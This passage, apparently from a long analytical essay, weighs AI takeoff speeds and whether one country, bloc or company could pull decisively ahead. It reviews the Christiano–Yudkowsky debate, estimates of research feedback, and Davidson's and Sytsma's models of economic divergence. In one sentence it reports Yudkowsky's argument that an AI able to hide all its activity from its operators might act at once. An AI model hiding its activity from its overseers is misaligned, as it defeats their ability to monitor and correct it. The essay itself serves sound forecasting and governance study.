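Christiano (2018) makes the best-known argument that gradual progress keeps rivals close in *Takeoff speeds*. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first. If that version is also almost as useful, the world will be full of very powerful AI by the time anyone has incredibly powerful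 AI.

Competition strengthens the argument. Suppose a project can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasons that six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and then made enormous profits for six months. The earlier system would also have given its owner a large military advantage, which could have been used to seize the later project's assets.

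Christiano defended this view in an exchange of messages with Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that if an AI can improve itself explosively in a day, then an AI that could do so in a month would have existed years earlier and taken off first. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving about as fast as they were, so its impact would double in roughly a year instead of weeks.

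Applied repeatedly, this reasoning implies that no project will ever have advanced AI while the rest of the world has nothing like it. But the leader's advantage over its nearest rival could still become large. If an intelligence explosion takes a month, a leader four months ahead will finish its own before the rival can begin one.

A takeoff that starts as gradually as Christiano expects can still end with a large gap between the leader and its closest rival. He mentioned doubling times that shorten from 12 months to 6 and then 3. The results below come from the accelerating formula, assuming that each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before and that the closest rival is always four months behind.

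| Months since the start | Leader's level | Time to next doubling | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 months | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 months | 1.3 |
| 18 | 4 | 3 months | 1.7 |
| 21 | 8 | 6 weeks | 2.3 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3 weeks | 3.7 |
| 23.6 | 64 | 6 days | 12 |

For most of the two years, the rival is nearly as capable as the leader, as Christiano expects. The gap opens at the end, when there is least time to react. If the rival's lag shrank in proportion to the doubling time, the ratio would stay at 1.2.

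Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this will tend to happen over shorter periods as progress accelerates. He doubts only that a company could do the same.

Gradual growth in one place doesn't imply equality between places. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, British output follows a smooth exponential curve with no visible break at the Industrial Revolution. Yet industrial Britain forced China to open its ports.

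### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before the one that matters, but denies that it will have almost as much effect. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the biological equipment behind human intelligence, but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. He also points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

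Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations, while at 0.999 it shrinks by about the same factor. Yudkowsky thinks AI could cross a similar threshold when its improvements to itself begin to compound. He expects it to go from mediocre to excellent at improving itself in about a month, or possibly an hour, in which case the AI from six months earlier would be no use as a defence.

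Behaviour could also change abruptly. He argues that an AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would have a reason to wait, whereas one that could hide all of it might act at once.

Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers design AI to be as useful as possible and will notice anything that helps. Yudkowsky answered that human evolution proves that a small change to a brain can make it far more general, whatever evolution was selecting for.

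They also disagreed about whether competition would prevent one project from suddenly jumping ahead. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. A team of about 15 people built it using Google's chips, and no other team of that size was attempting the same thing. He thinks the decisive AI could likewise come from an unusual prototype at the edge of a crowded field. Christiano thought AlphaGo jumped ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had set the previous records. Once an industry has invested trillions of dollars, he expects few cheap breakthroughs to be left for a single project.

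The record since 2021 mostly favours Christiano. Companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars, and the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024, with several companies close to the top. The large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026 are a partial exception. However, none of this directly tests Yudkowsky's claim about what happens after a threshold that AI may not have reached. When Christiano pressed him for predictions that could be tested sooner, he offered few, and said he would not be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's programming model, stagnated for five years or improved massively in two. His view could still be true, but it is hard to refute before it is too late.

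Both could also be right about different stages. Issawiki describes a "soft-hard" takeoff, in which progress is gradual until AI is somewhat below human level and then becomes very fast after a threshold. Rivals could then be close behind when the leader reaches the threshold, as Christiano expects, and still lose if the leader's fast improvement happened before they reached the threshold themselves.

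### How slow is slow enough?

For the timing argument to work, a moderate takeoff has to be slow compared with the copying lag, however long it takes by the calendar. If copying takes *C* months and rivals can defend themselves at any capability ratio up to *r*, the leader's doubling time has to satisfy

*T* > *C* / log₂ *r*.

If rivals take four months to copy the leader's advances, those that can tolerate a leader twice as capable as they are will be safe as long as capability takes more than four months to double. Those that can tolerate a leader 16 times as capable will be safe as long as it takes more than one month. A state with nuclear submarines can probably tolerate a much larger ratio than a company defending its computer network. The doubling time has to stay above a rival's threshold until that rival has defences that further progress can't overcome.

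The total length of takeoff is a poor guide to the size of a lead. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, takeoff lasts about twenty years, which is slow by Bostrom's standard. But the tenth doubling takes only a week. A rival four months behind would be safer in a five-year takeoff in which capability doubled every six months.

Doubling times are hard to measure because AI capability has no agreed unit. Yudkowsky asked Christiano what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be, and Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls. The estimates of catch-up progress described earlier do roughly that, and they range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold fall per year. At those rates, a developer whose methods were seven months out of date would need about 2 to 11 times as much compute as the leader for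 the same result.

At Epoch AI's central estimate of sixfold progress a year, a follower seven months behind is at a disadvantage by a factor of 2.8, which a rich follower can overcome by buying more chips. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at seven months, the factor would be about 35,000. To keep it at 2.8, the follower would have to cut the lag to three weeks.

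## How fast is takeoff likely to be?

Most writers who expect AI progress to become many times faster point to the software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and the better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the chips it already has. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last.

Economists compare the two effects with a number usually written *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, doubling the total research more than doubles the number of researchers, so the next doubling takes less time and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is below 1, the number of researchers grows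 more slowly than the amount of research needed for each doubling, and progress slows.

If twice as much research in a month also yields twice as much progress, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. That is 71% as long if *r* is 2, 89% if it is 1.2 and 119% if it is 0.8. So a loop can feed itself and still speed up very gradually. Before progress became ten times as fast, efficiency would have to rise 100-fold if *r* were 2, a millionfold if it were 1.2, and more than a quadrillion-fold if it were 1.07. (The earlier examples in which each doubling takes half as long as the last would need an infinitely large *r*.)

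### Estimates of *r*

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated *r* in a 2025 report for Forethought. They compared the growth rate of software efficiency in various areas of AI with the growth rate of the research going into it. If both triple every year, for example, *r* is 1. Their estimates ranged from 1 to 4, so they thought fully automating AI research could well set off a self-sustaining acceleration.

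*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) examines how far such an acceleration would go. Its model starts when AI has replaced every human researcher, which by itself makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast. Further acceleration depends on *r*, which falls as software approaches the limits of what is possible. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

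The limits are the most speculative part of the model. They come from interviews with people who guessed how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. A co-author later conceded, in the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, that the true uncertainty is far wider than in the simulations, which should make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range should also allow for limits closer than those in the simulations.

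Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for computer chess in 2024. Ho and Whitfill (2025) covered image recognition and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the latest estimate and collects the earlier ones.

| Estimate | Area | Central value of *r* | Range |
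|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several | none | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. Ho and Whitfill think the data are too weak to settle the matter and call for experiments. One reader of their article doubted that estimating *r* is the right approach and would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its difficulty learning on the job.

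Tadepalli changes the model as well as the numbers. The usual model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. This implies, for instance, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to become both cheaper to run and able to do a larger share of research tasks. Each kind of progress has its own *r*, and the lower *r* determines the pace of progress in the long run.

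The figure of 1.07 is for cheapness. For the share of tasks, Tadepalli gets 3.45, using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research that only people could do before.

Both values of *r* were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli stresses that the inputs are too poor to treat this as the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that cheapness was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

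Even 1.07 may be too high, because Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by staff growth at AI companies, and those companies have also been adding chips. If research input had grown as fast as the world's AI compute, about 3.3-fold a year, the same efficiency data would give an *r* of 0.77.

### Does research need more chips as well?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training a model. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, most researchers might be left waiting to run experiments.

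How serious this is depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Suppose labour and compute count equally, and a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers but no more compute. It does about 30 times as much research if *σ* is 2, but just under twice as much if *σ* is 0.5. With *σ* at 0.5, no number of extra researchers could more than double its research output.

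*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if *σ* is below 1, a software intelligence explosion can happen only if ideas become easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from figures on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their result depends on how they measured compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee, so using raw compute gave a *σ* of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers easily replace each other. But the leading models also grew, so experiments close to their size needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, they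 got a *σ* of −0.10, which they could not distinguish from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Both results rest on the same 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the real ratio was a different constant, both estimates of *σ* stay the same, but if it changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong. We can't tell from the data which result to believe.

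Better researchers might get around the bottleneck by choosing their experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. A lab that can draw the same conclusion from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. Human researchers already do this, so AI systems would have to keep getting better at it to get around the bottleneck.

A lack of new chips could slow the loop in another way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that nearly all of the algorithmic progress they could account for between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help large models more than small ones. A company that found many such methods but got no new chips could use only part of the gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have looked for these methods because they expected bigger computers.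 They might have looked for different ones if the number of chips had been fixed.

### Has AI sped up AI research yet?

AI companies' own reports show AI doing much more of the work of AI research than a year ago. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to make the ratings. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals.

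Cunningham and colleagues list similar figures. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview thought AI made them about four times as productive. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

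These numbers measure how much the companies use AI, or how useful their staff think it is, rather than how fast research advances. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

Outside estimates are less dramatic. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Self-reports like these can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

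Epoch's index has risen steadily since 2024, which also suggests that AI has not yet begun to accelerate research strongly. Each point on the index represents roughly the same proportional gain in compute or efficiency at any level, so a steady rise means steady exponential progress. Strong acceleration should have bent the line upwards. AI may still be helping a good deal, since the line would also stay straight if AI's help only made up for ideas getting harder to find.

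Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and researchers used the index to test whether the loop can sustain itself. They took *r* to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. The index rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each one-point rise therefore has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

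Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI probably gave engineers little or no help. If AI had made research four times as productive by the time Opus 4.8 came out, each point would have raised productivity by an average of 9%. For an average of 15%, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge that the loops are not yet strong enough, though they seem to be strengthening.

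The fourfold estimate comes from Anthropic's staff, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. With a twofold gain, METR's upper figure, each point raised productivity by only about 4%. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If AI had doubled productivity over just the last four points, each would have raised it by 19%, which is above the threshold.

An acceleration might also be narrow or brief. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to almost nothing, overall efficiency would at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts mostly in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. A spurt might barely affect the economy but could still upset the balance between rivals, because a computer can also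 quickly check whether a hack has worked.

None of this counts the effect of reinvested revenue. Companies can spend what they earn from better AI on more chips and data, and this loop could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone couldn't. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly than a loop driven by software alone. It also depends on building data centres, and local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

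Forecasts vary with the question. In August 2025, METR published a small survey on the chance that growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. A September paper by Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others was more tentative. According to the magazine Exame, it said that some extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

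These forecasts are compatible, because an AI that can build its successor may take as long to do so as people did, or each successor may be harder to build than the last. Davidson and Houlden's 60% is higher than the METR survey's figures partly because it assumes full automation.

### Months or weeks?

The estimates of *r* can give a rough length for takeoff. If software efficiency now triples every year and full automation makes progress eight times as fast (a middling value in Davidson and Houlden's range), the first doubling takes about four weeks. The table extends this to ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient. It assumes that *r* stays constant, that chips don't hold up research and that the rival stays seven months behind, as Chinese models have on average.

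| *r* | Ten doublings take | The last one takes | Leader's capability at the end, compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13 years | 5 years | 1.1 times |
| 0.8 | 23 months | 4 months | 3 times |
| 1 | 9 months | 4 weeks | about 200 times |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 10 days | rival has not started |
| 2 | 3 months | 1 day | rival has not started |

On these assumptions, takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's standard for most plausible values of *r*. A slow takeoff lasting decades would need an *r* of about 0.55 or less. A fast one would need a much bigger initial speed-up from automation. If automation made progress 32 times as fast and *r* were 2, the ten doublings would take a little over three weeks.

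The table probably makes takeoff look too quick. Companies are automating research gradually, so the eightfold jump would be spread out over time. A doubling in one day is also impossible if each improvement needs a new training run of several months. If experiments need more chips, a high *r* could have the same effect as a low one. A takeoff of a year or more therefore seems more likely than one of a few months, though there is little evidence for any figure.

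Even that could be too fast for a rival whose copying doesn't speed up. If AI made three years of today's progress in one year, a rival seven months behind would trail by as much progress as now takes 21 months. On Epoch's index that is about 25 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. To keep the gap as small as it is now, the rival would have to match the leader's models within ten weeks. DeepSeek matched the full o1 less than seven weeks after its release, but about 19 weeks after OpenAI released the preview.

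## Can a gradual takeoff still end with one dominant actor?

A rival that matches each new AI model within weeks might still fall behind economically. If a leading country earns more from AI and reinvests the money in chips and factories to earn still more, its lead could widen for years without any sudden jump. Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, asks whether one country could outgrow all the others combined. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models when an early lead keeps widening until a follower can no longer restore the balance.

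### Growing past half the world economy

Davidson's argument starts from accelerating growth, in which larger economies grow faster. The largest economy would then produce an ever larger share of world output, perhaps more than 99% in the end. It could do this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. (Other countries might attack to stop it, a possibility that Davidson sets aside.)

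Trade complicates this because countries that trade freely grow more as if they were a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the rest of the world would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. It also couldn't easily negotiate a bigger share, since it would lose out by refusing to trade. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can cut the others off without falling behind.

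Davidson finds it plausible that the United States could reach half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have a little over 70% of the total, and the same rise would give China two-thirds. But those four centuries include a long period before the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison put Britain's share at almost 3% in 1700 and about 9% in 1870. A threefold rise would leave the United States with about half of world output, right at the threshold.

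A bloc of countries could start with about half of world output. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%.

However, a bare majority gives a much smaller lead than a comfortable one. If two economies grow 3% a year and one is 50% larger, it is about 14 years ahead. If both later double every two years and the rival is still 14 years behind, the leader is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. The table shows the same calculation for other starting shares.

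| Leader's share of world output at the start | Head start at 3% growth | How often output must double for the leader to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% (the allied bloc) | 8 months | every 5 weeks |
| 60% | 14 years | every 2 years |
| 73% (the United States after an eightfold rise) | 33 years | every 5 years |

Davidson thinks a bloc of American allies is the most likely group to try this. The bloc would need extraordinarily fast growth to get far ahead of the rest of the world, unless AI first raised its share.

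### Doing without the rest of the world

One objection is that no country makes everything it needs. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country cut off from it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson doesn't find this objection convincing. He imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A leader with 60% of world output would still have 60% afterwards, and if output then doubled every year, it would be back to its old level in under two years. The leader could also separate gradually, so that its output never fell, or use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

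His example depends on everyone losing equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while everyone else's fell only from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its majority. The United States might well lose more than the others if it acted alone, because ASML and the chipmaker TSMC are both abroad. A bloc that included the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan would have fewer outside suppliers to replace.

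### Why diffusion is the harder problem

The only objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that other countries can copy what the leader invents. A leader might reach the required share of output, and it could put up with a temporary loss of trade. But copying raises the followers' growth for as long as it continues, as it did when Japan and China adopted existing technologies from richer countries.

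Davidson expects a lot of copying even if the United States has a large lead in AI. American companies would have plenty of AI to do intellectual work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are elsewhere. An American AI system might, for instance, show workers in Germany how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have, and those robots would then build more robots there. If several AI companies competed for the business, German companies might keep most of the profit.

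To prevent this, the American government would have to block many sales its own companies wanted to make, stop spies and hackers, and keep other countries from buying even one robot or chip they could take apart. In principle, it could allow a sale if the buyers paid for everything their country would learn from the product, but Davidson thinks this would take very impressive coordination. Blocking sales would make the United States poorer in the short run, and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies.

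Davidson can imagine two groups trying this. A small group that had seized power could use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, which would let it block trades that spread technology. Alternatively, the United States and its allies could try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending export controls on chips. China could lead a similar bloc if it were ahead in AI.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which let industrialising countries pull away from the rest. But it describes an American policy of seeking global dominance through technology exports. Those exports could make other countries depend on American suppliers, but they would also give those countries products to learn from.

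The last objection is that members of a winning bloc might fear being outgrown next. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the world economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of it from breaking away. Members might also accept the risk, or use AI to make promises they could not break.

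He concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

### Could the lead become permanent, or belong to a company?

Even a country that succeeded might lose its lead once growth levelled off. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the rest of that energy, it would have a permanent lead in energy even after its lead in technology ended. It is less clear that a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of the energy, since the others would have strong reasons to compete for it.

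A company would find it easier than a country to refuse trades that spread its technology, because its managers can decide for the whole company. But it would start with far less capital. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital, such as machines and buildings, at about $400 trillion. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI bought $1 trillion of capital nine months before a rival caught up. If its factories and robots could double their own number every month, it would end up with $512 trillion. If doubling took a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after human-level AI, it would have only $1.7 trillion.

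Davidson later decided that the more relevant moment was the end of a rapid burst of software progress, when the company's AI would be much more capable. That makes monthly doubling more plausible, though he still thinks a company is unlikely to succeed. The government would have strong security reasons to intervene. The company would also need help from firms like ASML, which could wait a few months and do business with its rival instead.

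### How a lead can feed itself

Davidson's argument depends on the size of whole economies. Sytsma examines what happens when AI technology, its use and its hardware reinforce one another. His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, *x*, compares how productive their AI systems are. The deployment gap, *z*, compares how widely their economies use AI, and the hardware gap, *h*, compares the chips and data centres that run it.

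Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The technology gap changes each year by

*φ* + *λx* · *x* + *β* · *z*.

The first term, *φ*, is a head start that fades after a few months or years, such as having better research teams. The second term describes how the current technology gap affects its future size. If *λx* is negative, the follower catches up by copying and doing its own research. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves about every five years. If *λx* is positive, better AI helps the leader improve AI faster than the follower can catch up. The last term is learning by doing, in which wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology, and *β* is the strength of this effect.

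If there is plenty of hardware, the deployment gap changes each year by

*ξ* + *ρ* · *x* + *λz* · *z*.

Here *ξ* is another temporary head start, and *ρ* measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. In the simulations, *λz* is always negative because markets fill up and followers imitate successful uses. Once the head starts end, leads fade if *λx* + *λz* is negative and *λx* × *λz* is greater than *β* × *ρ*. This means the two gaps must tend to shrink on balance, and this shrinkage must be stronger than the help that technology and deployment give each other.

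In Sytsma's illustrative "scaling wall" case, leads erode quickly and wider use of AI barely improves the technology. In the "development flywheel" case, leads erode almost as quickly, but technology and deployment strongly reinforce each other.

| Case | *λx* and *λz* (each) | *β* | *ρ* | *λx* × *λz* | *β* × *ρ* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.005 | leads fade |
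| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.81 | leads grow |

A worked example shows why the products matter. In the scaling wall, a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of 0.1/0.25, or 0.4. That deployment gap can sustain a technology gap of only 0.4 × 0.05/0.25, or 0.08, which is 8% of the original, so the lead fades. In the flywheel, the same calculation gives a technology gap about 20 times the original, so the lead grows even though the follower is always copying.

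With unlimited hardware, the flywheel's gaps would double about once a year. The gaps are logarithms, so each doubling squares the ratio between the leader and the follower. A 10% lead in technology and deployment would become a 21% lead after one year, a 46% lead after two and a more than 400-fold lead after six.

In practice, the leader would soon run short of chips. That slows the growth of its lead but doesn't necessarily stop it, because a richer bloc can buy more hardware. If *μ* measures how much a lead in income adds to the hardware gap each year, and *λh* is the rate at which that gap would otherwise shrink, the lead can keep growing when

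*β* × *μ* > *λx* × (*λh* + *μ*).

For the flywheel, with *μ* at 0.1 and *λh* at −0.2, the comparison is 0.09 against 0.02. The gaps then double about every four and a half years instead of every year. A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader, because the follower has less money to overcome it.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew 4,000 sets of them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years with each set. The range for *μ*, for example, runs from roughly today's level of investment in AI infrastructure to something like wartime mobilisation. The runs also differed in how long the leader's head start lasted and how quickly investment responded to higher productivity.

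In about 20% of runs, the two blocs converged. In 39 to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower.

| Length of head start | Reached a hundredfold gap, fast investment | Reached a hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
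| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A hundredfold gap in income within 20 years would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that year's spending would equal ten years of the follower's income.

The remaining runs kept diverging, but slowly. On average, the leader ended only about 30% richer, which is far from dominance. A longer head start had little effect on whether the blocs converged, but it made a hundredfold gap more likely.

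Technology was self-reinforcing (*λx* was positive) in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. In 80 of the remaining runs, the leader got there mainly by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in only two by the flywheel alone. The flywheel was rare because growing use of AI usually ran into a shortage of hardware. Sytsma's summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years.

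### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's construction of new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and rules on what governments may buy. The table shows how often the strong version of each kept the gap below a hundredfold in runs that would otherwise have reached it.

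| Strong measures at a fivefold gap | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped, especially when technology was self-reinforcing. Strong denial then worked about a quarter of the time if it began early enough.

The 11.5% figure is low partly because the simulated measures were small. Even strong denial lowered *λx* by only 0.06, so it could turn *λx* negative only when *λx* started below 0.06, which is the lowest 12% of its positive range of 0 to 0.50. More drastic action, such as destroying data centres, might do much more, but the simulations didn't include it.

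Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. The United States can restrict chip sales to China because American and allied companies dominate the supply. If the United States were the leader, China would have to find a comparable weak point, perhaps in the minerals or manufactured parts that go into American hardware.

### How much weight can the model bear?

The model is better for showing how a lead can grow than for estimating how likely this is. The share of runs that produced a result isn't the real-world probability of that result, because the share depends on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the numbers. The range for *λx* matters most. Its values were drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Any positive value makes the blocs diverge in this model, since *λz* and *λh* are always negative and *μ* is too small to change the result. Five-eighths of the range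 is positive, so about 62% of the runs had to diverge whatever the other numbers were. If the range had stopped at 0.10, about 42% of runs would have converged instead of about 21%, assuming that runs with a negative *λx* behaved as before.

The results therefore depend mostly on whether technology is self-reinforcing. The gap reached a hundredfold in 78% of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive *λx*, but in only about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative one. *λx* is positive only if AI accelerates its own improvement enough to outpace copying, and the published estimates of *r* leave it uncertain whether that improvement would accelerate at all.

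The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma derived it from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, then assumed that a quarter of the speed-up would stay out of the follower's reach. The result is how much faster the leader's technology might grow, about 0.5 a year in natural logarithms. But the model multiplies this number by the size of the gap, also in logarithms, so a leader whose technology was already a hundred times better would gain 2.3 a year, equivalent to multiplying its lead by ten each year.

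That happens because the model is linear, so the feedback stays equally strong however large the gap becomes. Sytsma accepts that this is a simplification, and notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but not grow forever.

A formula in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) shows how. A follower that gets its technology from abroad gains each year a fraction *c* of the difference between the leader's level and its own, where *c* depends on how open it is to trade and how well it can absorb new technology. If the leader grows at a constant rate *g*, the ratio between them settles at

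1 + *g*/*c*.

If the leader grows at 30% a year and the follower closes a tenth of the gap each year, the leader ends up four times as advanced. If the leader blocked trade and protected its secrets so that the follower closed only a hundredth of the gap each year, the leader would end up 31 times as advanced. So diffusion can limit a lead without closing it, and the limit rises if the leader's growth keeps accelerating or if the leader blocks diffusion as Davidson describes.

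But followers don't always catch up faster when they are further behind. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The formula probably fits a follower like China, which has the engineers and factories to use what it copies, much better than a country without them. This gives some support to the multipolar view, because the countries best able to catch up are also the ones most able to check the leader, but their number could still become very small.

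The model also leaves out alliances and force. It has only two blocs, so no third country can join the follower, sell it chips or lend it money when the leader pulls ahead. A lead in income also does not guarantee control, since a secure nuclear deterrent can protect even a very poor state. A follower without such a deterrent would be much more exposed, because a leader a hundred times as rich could outspend it on arms as well as data centres.

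## Would a multipolar balance last?

The arguments about copying, coordination costs and timing concern the distribution of power during takeoff. Even if several actors come through takeoff able to check one another, they could later become one. A government could merge its country's AI projects, or a small group could seize a state by controlling its AI. States could also create a common authority by treaty, and AI systems with different owners could start acting together. (One country could outgrow the rest as well, as the previous section explained.)

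### One national project

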